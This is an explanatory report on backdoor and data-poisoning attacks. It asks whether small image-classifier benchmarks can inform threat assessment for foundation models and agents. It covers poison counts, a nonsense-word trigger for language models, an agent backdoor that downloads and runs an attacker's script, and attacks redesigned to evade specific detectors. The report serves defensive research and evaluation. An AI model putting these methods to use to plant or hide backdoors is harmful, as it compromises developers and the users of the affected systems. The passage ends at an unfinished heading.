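# Can small-scale backdoor benchmarks inform threat assessment for foundation models?

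## What is a backdoor, and what does a threat assessment need to know about it?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a neural network while it is being made, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Some researchers and US agencies call it a "trojan". Since 2017 researchers have compared most attacks and defences on small image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into fixed categories. Governments and companies now worry more about foundation models. These have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and developers train them on a large part of the public web before adapting them into assistants and into agents that run commands on a computer. Whether the small experiments can inform a judgement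 about these large systems depends on the specific claim they are used to support.

### A stop sign and a nonsense word

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to recognise US traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The network classified clean signs about as accurately as one trained without those pictures, but it classified most stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

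The network learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on the examples supplied, and a rule linking yellow squares to speed limits reduces errors on the doctored pictures while barely increasing errors on the rest. Gu and his co-authors found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training text alone, without falsifying any labels. In experiments that the AI company Anthropic ran with two British institutes, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was gibberish. Each doctored document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.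 A model that learns to predict these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger.

### Counting the poison and measuring the effect

Both attacks work by data poisoning, which means planting altered or false examples in the data a model trains on. The notation of Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, covers the image case. A training set holds N examples, each an input x with a correct label y. The attacker picks M of them and applies a function φ that adds the trigger t, so that x becomes φ(x, t). Four quantities follow:

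- Poison count = M
- Poisoning rate = M / N
- Attack success rate (ASR) = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour / all triggered inputs tested
- Clean accuracy = trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly / all trigger-free inputs tested

An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an honest model. With the yellow square as the trigger, the ASR was 90.3% and clean accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the honest model.

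The count of poisoned samples and the poisoning rate are interchangeable only when the dataset size, N, is fixed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the gibberish experiments, gives the rates for 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. Those documents make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the same count produces rates that differ more than twentyfold. The unit also matters, since a rate may refer to pictures, documents or tokens.

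A classifier gives one answer per picture, but a language model usually samples its answers and may respond differently each time, so its ASR depends on how many attempts are counted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) reports a version in which a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. If each attempt worked independently 5% of the time, this measure would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The 32-attempt figure is suitable when an attacker gets many tries, while the single-attempt figure gives the risk on one encounter.

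A backdoored model can have high ASR and high clean accuracy yet still respond to the wrong trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. A backdoor that similar triggers can activate is easier to discover by accident.

The stop-sign attack was a dirty-label attack because its labels were false. Anyone who looked through the training set could have noticed stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and puts the trigger only on examples that already belong to the target category, so the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence for that category. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's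 terms from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared collection, but antivirus software assigns the label.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in *BadNets* is either a company that trains a network for a customer or a stranger who uploads a trained network for others to download. The attacker can poison the data, change the training settings or set parameter values by hand. The only constraints are that the network must have the design the customer chose and pass the customer's accuracy check on held-out examples.

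Someone who posts poisoned pages on the web is in a much weaker position than an attacker who controls training. Hu and colleagues model an outsider who can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of its tokens. The outsider does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the later training or the format in which the finished agent will receive its instructions. They also get only one attempt, whereas an attacker who controls training can test the result and try again. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standard comparison of image attacks and defences, also distinguishes attackers who control only data from those who control training too. An ASR achieved by controlling training is weak evidence of what an attacker who controls only data could achieve.

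More rarely, an attacker inserts a backdoor by changing the network's architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which concludes a long US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, lists this route alongside poisoned data and altered weights (the bulk of a network's parameters).

After a backdoor is planted, somebody or something must still present the trigger. The Post-it note fits Vassilev and colleagues' description of backdoor attacks as needing control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Some other triggers don't require the attacker to control the inputs. For example, Hu and colleagues also test file paths that contain a particular company's name, which the victim's own computer would supply during normal work.

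### How a foundation model is made, and where poison can enter

Developers build a foundation model and turn it into an agent in stages, which differ in how much data they use and who can access that data.

1. Pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, much of it from the web. Anyone who can publish a page can try to get poison in. Some dataset publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents.
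2. Supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on worked examples of good responses. These sets are far smaller and the developer usually curates them, but outside contractors or public repositories may supply part of the material. For agents the examples include trajectories, step-by-step records of an agent at work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how an attacker could tamper with the environment in which developers collect trajectories, so that the poisoned behaviour ends up in the records.
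3. Preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The developer may first train a separate model to predict the preferences and use its scores as a reward, or may train directly on the pairs. A dishonest annotator can poison the comparisons.
4. Reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as writing a working shell command, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Poison would have to sit in the tasks, the environment or the checking program.
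5. Deployment as an agent. The developer connects the model to software that feeds it files and web pages and carries out the commands it writes. Training is over, so this stage ordinarily plants nothing, but it is where the trigger arrives.

Stages 2 to 4 make up post-training. Altered weights can enter at any handover between organisations, for instance when a company downloads a pretrained model and does only the fine-tuning itself.

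### The questions of a threat assessment

NIST's guide treats risk as a combination of how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. An assessor can break this into five questions for backdoors.

A threat assessment first needs to establish whether the attacker can reach the training data or the weights. It then needs to estimate how much poison, money and skill the attack would take. Anthropic argues that attackers have been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a training set, and less by the exact number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

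Persistence is whether the backdoor survives later training. It matters a great deal for poison that enters at stage 1, because three more stages follow, but hardly at all for a classifier that is deployed without further training.

The harm a backdoor can cause depends on what the model's output is used for. A backdoored model that reads road signs returns a wrong label, which is dangerous if the label is used to steer a car. In the agent that Hu and colleagues study, the backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time after deployment, so they do not have to decide what harm to cause when they plant the backdoor.

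Detectability is whether a defender would find the backdoor in the data, in the finished model or while the model is in use. Detection is difficult partly because a backdoor can be hard to tell from an ordinary fault. Reese and colleagues say that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a network that consistently misreads one category can look much like a sabotaged one. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs after training to cause errors in a network without a backdoor, create similar confusion.

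Backdoor detectors are usually evaluated by ROC-AUC. A detector gives every model a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. ROC-AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold changes.

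A detector's benchmark score doesn't show how common backdoors are in practice. In TrojAI's test sets, roughly half of the models had one. On such a test set, if a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, about nine in ten of its alarms are correct. If the same detector scans 1,000 downloaded models and only one has a backdoor, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one.

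It also leaves out how the attacker might respond. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it. Many detectors for image models search for a small patch that flips the classification, so an attacker might tint the whole picture sepia instead. TrojAI's testers built triggers of this kind. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, since the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. That seems right for an attacker who posts poisoned web pages. An attacker who supplies finished weights is better placed, because they can run the published detectors themselves and retrain the model until it passes.

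### Five kinds of claim

People draw different conclusions from the same backdoor experiment, and one can be true while another is false. The examples below illustrate the form of each conclusion and are not findings.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It can be done | "An attacker who controls only the training data can plant a backdoor in this type of model." |
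| Trend | It gets easier or harder with scale | "The larger the model, the smaller the poisoning rate an attacker needs." |
| Ranking | A beats B | "Pruning neurons removes backdoors more reliably than retraining on clean data." |
| Amount | How much poison the attack needs | "Three hundred poisoned documents are enough." |
| Assurance | This defence or model is safe | "The model passed the scan, so it has no backdoor." |

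One working attack shows that an attack is possible, at least in the system where it worked. Showing a trend requires testing several model sizes with other conditions held steady, and extending it past the largest size tested is extrapolation. The ranking of two methods can flip when the dataset, trigger or settings change, even if both still work. An amount measured for one trigger, behaviour and training recipe may change when any of them does. Assurance is the hardest claim to support because it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, so even a long list of failed attacks can't prove it, though a single success would refute it.

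## What do the small backdoor benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

BackdoorBench is a software collection that runs published attacks against published defences on the same datasets and networks. Wu and colleagues released it in 2022 and enlarged it in 2024, with a public leaderboard and a library of downloadable backdoored models. They built it because they had found that researchers with a new method usually tested it against a few earlier ones, on a few datasets and networks, and under differing assumptions about the attacker. Readers could not tell whether a new defence was better than an old one or had only faced an easier test. Schwarzschild and colleagues had made a similar complaint about data poisoning research in their 2020 benchmark paper.

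Shared conditions make rankings fairer, but whether the scores are relevant to a foundation model depends on what those conditions are. The easiest way to see them is to follow a single evaluation.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluator starts with a dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as airplanes, dogs and ships. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the settings for the remaining steps in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, the appendix to the 2022 version. To mount the *BadNets* attack at a poisoning rate of 10%, the evaluator pastes a white square of three by three pixels into the bottom right corner of 5,000 training images and labels them all as airplanes. The evaluator then trains PreAct-ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers, from scratch for 100 passes through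 the data. The finished network has an ASR of 95.0% and a clean accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 93.9% for a network trained on clean data.

The defence, adversarial neuron pruning, relies on the observation that neurons involved in a backdoor are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. The defender gets the trained network and a clean sample equal to 5% of the training data, disturbs the weights, and removes the neurons that react most. At the usual removal threshold of 0.2, ASR falls to 8.1% and clean accuracy to 86.9%. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true category, rises from 4.7% to 83.3%, so the pruned network usually classifies a dog with a white square as a dog.

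The 2024 version also has a single score for each pairing, the defence effectiveness rating:

Rating = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

In this example the rating is (0.869 − 0.044 + 1) / 2, or about 0.91. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The formula gives equal weight to a one-point change in ASR and a one-point change in clean accuracy, which few users would. When the researchers raised the pruning threshold to 0.6, ASR fell to 0.07%, but clean accuracy fell to 70.3%, so the network got about three in ten ordinary photographs wrong. The rating for that result is still 0.87.

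The benchmark has five poisoning rates, which come to these numbers of images:

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (50,000 images) | GTSRB (39,209 images) | Tiny ImageNet (100,000 images) | ASR of the white square on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 39 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 196 | 500 | 50.1% |
| 1% | 500 | 392 | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,960 | 5,000 | 88.7% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 3,921 | 10,000 | 95.0% |

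Fifty poisoned images have almost no effect when the trigger is the white square, but they give an attack success rate (ASR) of 56% when it is a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole photograph.

The same poisoning rate means more poisoned images in a larger dataset. In a small trial on the full ImageNet dataset, Wu and colleagues got an ASR of 75.9% from the patch attack at a rate of 0.1%. The attack had failed at that rate on CIFAR-10. But ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 0.1% is roughly 1,280 images, some 25 times as many as on CIFAR-10, and the higher ASR may not mean that a larger dataset makes the attack much easier.

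### What the 11,492 pairs cover

In 2022 Wu and colleagues tested 8 attacks, each against 9 defences and against no defence, at 5 poisoning rates on 5 networks and 4 datasets, for a total of 8,000 evaluations. By January 2024 they had implemented 16 attacks and 27 defences, and they ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences. The datasets are the four in the table above: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 categories), GTSRB (43 categories of German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (200 categories). The later tests used four networks. Three of them, PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny, are convolutional networks, which build up a classification from small patches of the picture. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer and shares its basic design with large language models. In their standard forms, the four networks have between about 11 million and 144 million parameters.

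There are 15,360 possible combinations of the 12 attacks, 16 defences, 5 poisoning rates, 4 networks and 4 datasets, and the researchers report 11,492 attack-defence pairs. Some combinations are impossible, which probably accounts for much of the difference. In CIFAR-100, for example, each category has 500 training images, or 1% of the training set, so a clean-label attack, which poisons only images in the target category, can't reach a rate of 5%. Some pruning defences also need a type of layer that not every network has.

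In a July 2024 revision, Wu and colleagues list 20 attacks and 32 defences in the software, but the grid of results covers only 12 attacks and 16 defences, and the number of pairs is still 11,492.

Even within this grid, the results depend heavily on the dataset and the network. Most defences score much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets, although its images are only 64 by 64 pixels. In the 2022 tests, four of the eight attacks, including the white square, failed to plant a backdoor in the network EfficientNet-B3. This may be because the network learned everything badly, not because it is naturally resistant. The researchers trained every network from scratch with a basic recipe, and this one reached a clean accuracy of only 65% on CIFAR-10.

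A trial with ViT-B/16 raises a similar doubt. The researchers fine-tuned a copy that others had pretrained on ImageNet, using poisoned CIFAR-10 images. All six attacks worked, and the three defences did badly. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the ASR of the white square from 94% to 9% but also cut clean accuracy from 95% to 42%. The researchers infer that defences proven on convolutional networks may not suit transformers. But they kept the settings they had used for the other networks, and gentler fine-tuning might have preserved more clean accuracy.

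More poison doesn't always help the attacker. A defence called anti-backdoor learning sets aside the 1% of training images that the network learns fastest, on the theory that poisoned images are easy to learn, and then makes the network unlearn them. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 images it set aside were poisoned. At 5% none were, and the defence failed. Wu and colleagues conclude that heavy poisoning makes the poisoned images stand out, and they name defence against lightly poisoned data as an open problem. Light poisoning is the main worry for foundation models. The lowest poisoning rate in BackdoorBench is about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, although the first is a share of images and the second a share of tokens.

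### Which methods get in

Wu and colleagues include a method if it is a classic or appeared recently in a leading conference or journal, and if others can easily implement it and reproduce its results. They exclude methods that have several steps and depend on a third-party algorithm or a heuristic, because such methods have too many settings and give uncertain results.

This rule makes sense for comparing algorithms, because rankings need reproducible scores. But an attacker can train twenty models with an unreliable method and upload the one that works, and the benchmark would not record that success. The rule therefore probably makes attackers who control training look weaker than they are. It matters less for an attacker who posts poisoned web pages and gets one attempt, because unreliability does handicap them. The rule also excludes elaborate defences, so the overall direction of the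 bias is unclear.

The choice of settings has a similar effect. The researchers use the values that a method's inventors recommend. If there are none, they find values that reproduce the published results in one experimental setup and use them everywhere else. They argue that nobody would know the best values in practice, so a method's sensitivity to its settings is part of its performance. That seems right for a defender facing an unknown attack, but it understates what an attacker can do by adjusting and retesting before releasing a model.

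Random variation is a smaller worry. The main 2022 results come from one fixed random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated part of the work with five seeds, the overall trends held, but the results of two defences varied widely. For one of them, anti-backdoor learning, this happened mostly at low poisoning rates.

The more serious problem is that the attacks aren't adapted to the defences they face. Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which "more advanced adaptive defense or attack methods" quickly defeat each new idea, yet their benchmark runs each attack against every defence with the attack's settings fixed in advance. The July 2024 revision added BELT, an attack designed to evade leading defences. But including an attack built to evade earlier defences doesn't test what an attacker could do by studying the particular defence in use.

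### TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a smaller collection, *TrojanZoo*, with 8 attacks and 14 defences, and ran a wider range of tests on each. It also covers only image classifiers, but its usual attacker instead supplies a pretrained network that the victim then adapts. The researchers averaged results over ten backdoored models for each attack and setting.

They also measured how defences affect a network without a backdoor. Adversarial retraining, which trains the network further on deliberately misleading inputs, lowered the ASR of every attack by more than 80 percentage points. But it also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, even on a network without a backdoor. An organisation that retrained every downloaded model this way would lose accuracy on each one, although most of them are probably clean.

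Pang and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive when the victim adapts the network. Retraining only the last part of a CIFAR-10 network barely changed the attack success rate (ASR). Retraining the whole network cut the ASR of the *BadNets* attack from 72% to 30%, but that of Latent Backdoor, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, fell only from 100% to 95%. The order reversed when the researchers moved backdoors to a new dataset, from a ten-category subset of ImageNet to CIFAR-10. *BadNets* kept an ASR of 77%, while Latent Backdoor dropped to 10%, about what random guessing among ten categories would give. The researchers suspect that the stronger attacks fit their original training data too closely.

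Pang and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations for assuming an attacker who never reacts, so they redesigned one attack to evade each of four defences. One defence, STRIP, blends each incoming image with clean images and raises an alarm if the network's output hardly changes, because a trigger tends to control the output even after blending. Blending makes the trigger fainter, so the attacker trains the network to respond only to the full-strength trigger and ignore faint copies. With a trigger of six by six pixels, this reduced STRIP's detection rate for triggered images by more than 85 percentage points. The redesigned attack also did much better against the other three defences. Tests of one attack against four defences can't show that every defence would fail, but they do show that a good score against a fixed attack guarantees little about how a defence will perform against an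 attacker who adapts.

### The distance to a foundation model

The table compares the BackdoorBench grid with the setting that laboratories and governments worry about. Its last column lists the threat assessment question that each difference leaves unanswered.

| | BackdoorBench | Foundation model or agent | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One of 10 to 200 fixed labels | Free text or commands | What harm could the backdoor do? |
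| Training | Usually one run | Pretraining and several later stages | Would the backdoor last? |
| Data | A closed, labelled dataset that the evaluator edits | Largely web text that the developer collects and filters | Could an attacker get the poison in? |
| Trigger | The evaluator knows it | The defender doesn't know it, or whether there is one | Would the defender find the backdoor? |
| Attacker | Fixed in advance | May know the defence and design around it | Would the defence still work? |
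| Size | About 11 million to 144 million parameters | Billions of parameters or more | How much poison, money and skill would it take? |

When a model can only choose among fixed labels, every successful attack produces a wrong label. The attack success rate counts these errors, but nothing in the grid measures how harmful each one would be. Wu and colleagues also ran a small text trial on BERT, an early language model, using two attacks and one defence. The attacks succeeded and the defence did poorly, partly because it looks for out-of-place words, which these attacks don't need. But the task was still to sort texts into a few categories, such as offensive or inoffensive. An agent can do many different things after a trigger, so an evaluator would have to decide which of them count as a successful attack and how bad each one is.

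The benchmark's nearest equivalent to later training is the fine-tuning defence, in which the defender retrains the backdoored network on clean images of the same kind and for the same task. A developer who turns a pretrained model into an assistant isn't trying to remove a backdoor, and the new training material may have little to do with the trigger. The result could be better or worse for the attacker, and the grid doesn't show which. TrojanZoo's fine-tuning tests come closer, but they still involve one round of retraining on an image task.

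The benchmarks don't test whether an attacker could get access to the training data. The software picks the images, adds the trigger and, for a dirty-label attack, changes the labels, so no one has to get past a filter, buy a web domain or guess which pages a company will collect. A result at a poisoning rate of 1% shows what happens if an attacker controls 1% of the data, but not whether anyone could control that much.

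Evaluators know the trigger, which makes their job much easier than a defender's. Without the trigger, nobody can calculate ASR, so a company that has just pruned a suspicious model can't check whether the pruning worked. The paired results also come from attacked models, so they don't show how often a defence would raise a false alarm on a clean one. The researchers found that some backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. On CIFAR-10, a network with a backdoor triggered by a patch in the top left corner also responds to one in the top right, though not to one in the bottom corners. This could help a defender search for an unknown trigger, but the pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100.

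The attacks in BackdoorBench do not adapt to the defence, which matters most for claims that a defence is secure. A high defence rating is evidence that the defence stops the attacks included in the benchmark, at the settings chosen for them. A low rating is more informative, because a defence that fails against an attack not designed to evade it is unlikely to do better against one that is.

BackdoorBench's networks are much smaller than foundation models, and the benchmark can't show how size affects attacks even within its own range. Its four networks differ in design as well as in number of parameters, so if an attack works better on one of them, we can't tell whether size is the reason. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have concentrated on image classification and plan to add large language models and other foundation models. BackdoorLLM, a separate benchmark, already covers language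 models.

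## Do benchmark results hold for larger image datasets and networks?

The easiest way to test whether benchmark results transfer is to move from small images to large ones, because the task stays the same and researchers can reuse the same attacks and defences. If a result fails this test, there is little reason to trust it for a language model, which differs in many other ways too. The large dataset is usually ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories.

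Most researchers do not test backdoor defences on larger image datasets. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on these defences from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), but only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). They write in their introduction that defences almost never face such an attacker, but the 58% comes from their detailed count and is the better figure. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

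### Thirteen defences, two datasets

Abad and his co-authors then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing. They list 16 defences, though they also give the number as 15. They used three of these only to judge whether a model had a backdoor, and ran them on the smaller datasets. The main comparison tested the other 13 on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four networks, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

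On ImageNet-1K, three of the 13 defences didn't finish within ten hours. Of the other ten, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and kept the network useful. Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the data before training. The table shows average results for seven of the defences at a poisoning rate of 1%. For comparison, networks trained on clean data without a defence averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

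| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BaDExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
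| Spectral Signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |

NAD and PDB were among the best defences on CIFAR-100, where they cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the simpler triggers to 1% or less. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on trusted images and then trains the suspect network to match the copy's internal activity. On ImageNet-1K, this reduced the network's accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. Metasift did poorly on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, so anyone choosing a defence from the CIFAR-100 results would have rejected it.

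The ASR column is misleading without clean accuracy. I-BAU has an ASR of 0.9%, but the defended network also misclassifies 98% of ordinary photographs. NAD's 50% ASR appears even when none of the training images are poisoned. The ruined networks probably give the same answer for every image, and in about half of the runs that answer is the attacker's target.

These results do not settle how well the methods work, for two reasons. The researchers used each defence's default settings throughout, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are. The averages also cover different attacks, because two of the five failed to plant a backdoor on ImageNet-1K and the results there include only the other three.

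The failures of two attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, on ImageNet-1K also changed how the attacks ranked. On ResNet-18 with no defence, AdvDoor's average attack success rate (ASR) was 99% on CIFAR-100 but 0.02% on ImageNet-1K. The average ASR of the Blended attack, which lays a faint picture over the whole photograph, rose from 51% to 85%. Narcissus failed partly because it is a clean-label attack, which poisons only images already in the target category. Each ImageNet-1K category holds only about 0.1% of the images, too few for even the lowest poisoning rate in the comparison.

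### An attack that stops working when the categories double

Most backdoors make the model assign every image containing the trigger to one category that the attacker chose in advance. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) presents a backdoor that lets the attacker pick any category at the time of use by changing the trigger. The paper compares it with a baseline, a simple extension of the *BadNets* attack that gives each category its own random pattern of coloured squares.

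The new attack designs the patterns so that related categories share parts of them:

1. The attacker runs 25 images from each category through a publicly available network and records the network's internal representation of each image.
2. A statistical method compresses each representation to the 30 numbers that best separate the categories, and the attacker averages these numbers within each category.
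3. For each of the 30 numbers, a category gets a 1 if its average is above the mean for all categories and a 0 if it isn't. This gives each category a code of 30 bits.
4. The attacker prints the code as a grid of black and white squares in the corner of a training image and labels the image with that category.

Schneider and his co-authors put 12,000 poisoned images into each of three datasets, which contain the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest categories of a bigger ImageNet collection.

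| Dataset | Images | Poisoned images per category | Poisoning rate | ASR of the baseline | ASR of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-2K | 3.0 million | 6 | 0.40% | 99.98% | 99.73% |
| ImageNet-4K | 5.5 million | 3 | 0.22% | 0.03% | 91.75% |
| ImageNet-6K | 7.8 million | 2 | 0.15% | 0.02% | 47.31% |

On the smallest dataset, the baseline is ahead by a quarter of a point, but either attack would work. With twice as many categories, the baseline doesn't work at all.

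The baseline fails because the network has to learn each random pattern separately, from a handful of images. In the ImageNet-1K runs, the network learned the patterns only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to memorise individual training images. Developers often stop training at about that point to prevent memorisation. The baseline therefore works almost perfectly if there is enough poison for the network to learn the patterns earlier, and hardly works at all otherwise. The network learns the new attack gradually throughout training, because a poisoned image for one category also teaches it squares that appear in the triggers for others.

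Schneider and colleagues tested this sharing. They poisoned a single image in each of 100 categories and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount increased, the new attack's ASR on the 100 lightly poisoned categories rose from almost zero to over 70%, while the baseline's did not improve.

The ranking may have reversed because the baseline had too few poisoned images per category, rather than because of the dataset's size. On ImageNet-1K, the baseline's ASR was 0.1% with two poisoned images per category (2,000 in total), 2.1% with five (5,000) and 100% with eight (8,000). Across all the datasets, it failed with five or fewer per category and worked with six or more, though the exact threshold means little because the networks and the length of training also differed. With 8,000 poisoned images on ImageNet-1K, the baseline even beat the new attack, which reached only 95.7%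 because 30 bits are too few to give every category a distinct code.

The same researchers also tried four defences, including NAD, on ImageNet-1K. They started from settings that earlier work had tuned to remove a *BadNets* backdoor from ImageNet-1K networks, and they halted any defence that reduced clean accuracy by more than 2%. This time the networks stayed accurate on clean images, but the backdoors remained. The largest fall in ASR was ten percentage points, and with 5,000 or more poisoned images no defence reduced ASR by more than two points. Better settings can therefore prevent NAD from severely damaging a large network without making it an effective defence.

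The limit on lost accuracy explains some of this. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *BaDExpert* that NAD cut the ASR of the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.8%, but also lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Schneider and his co-authors likewise found that defences weaken the backdoor more if the defender tolerates a bigger loss of accuracy. To remove their backdoor completely by fine-tuning within the limit, they needed about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,000 images, which is more than all but a few defenders could check by hand.

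### Results that carried over, at least in part

Xie and his co-authors were proposing a defence of their own, BaDExpert, which checks each picture as it arrives. The defender makes two copies of the suspect network. One copy gets a little further training on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, so it forgets how to classify ordinary pictures but keeps the backdoor. The other gets further training with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. When the original network gives an answer, the defender computes:

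Score = confidence of the correctly trained copy in that answer / confidence of the wrongly trained copy in that answer

A low score means that mainly the copy with the intact backdoor supports the answer, and the defender rejects the picture.

BaDExpert detects images that contain a backdoor trigger, rather than backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, its average ROC-AUC was 99.0% across 12 attacks. On ImageNet-1K, its ROC-AUC was between 99.9% and 100% in five tests with three networks, including a vision transformer. The attack success rate was below 5% in every test, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The defender needed about 6,000 clean images.

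Abad and colleagues also tested BaDExpert and found nearly the opposite, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that a defence can keep its performance on larger images. In their experiments, ASR on ImageNet-1K stayed between 57% and 69%, depending on the poisoning rate. The cause of the disagreement is unclear. The two teams set up their attacks differently, and the default settings in the published code may not have suited the later tests. The scoring may also have differed. BaDExpert blocks images and leaves the original network unchanged, so an evaluator who doesn't count a blocked image as a failed attack will see little improvement. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, neither is a very reliable guide to how BaDExpert would perform elsewhere.

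In another case, whether the defence carried over depended on the attack. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) improved on ordinary pruning by learning two opposite ways to prune the same network. One is meant to remove the backdoor and keep normal performance, and the other is meant to do the reverse. They ran their main tests with BackdoorBench's software, then tried three attacks on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet whose images are larger than CIFAR-10's.

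With 100 clean images per category, the median ASR on ImageNette was 1.9% for an attack that reduces the number of colours in the picture and 0.9% for one that generates a different trigger for each picture. For *BadNets*, the oldest and simplest of the three attacks, it was 63%, compared with 2.4% on CIFAR-10. With ten clean images per category, the median ASR for *BadNets* on ImageNette was 90%. Dunnett and colleagues write that the ImageNette results closely match those on the smaller datasets, which is true of the first two attacks but not of *BadNets*.

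The ImageNette tests used only one type of network, and a separate trial suggests that the type affects the results. When the researchers adapted their method to a vision transformer trained on traffic signs, the ASR of *BadNets* fell to 7% or less, while the attack with a different trigger for each picture kept an ASR of at least 67%. This reversed the earlier pattern, in which *BadNets* was the hardest attack to remove and the other was easy.

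### Are larger networks easier to backdoor?

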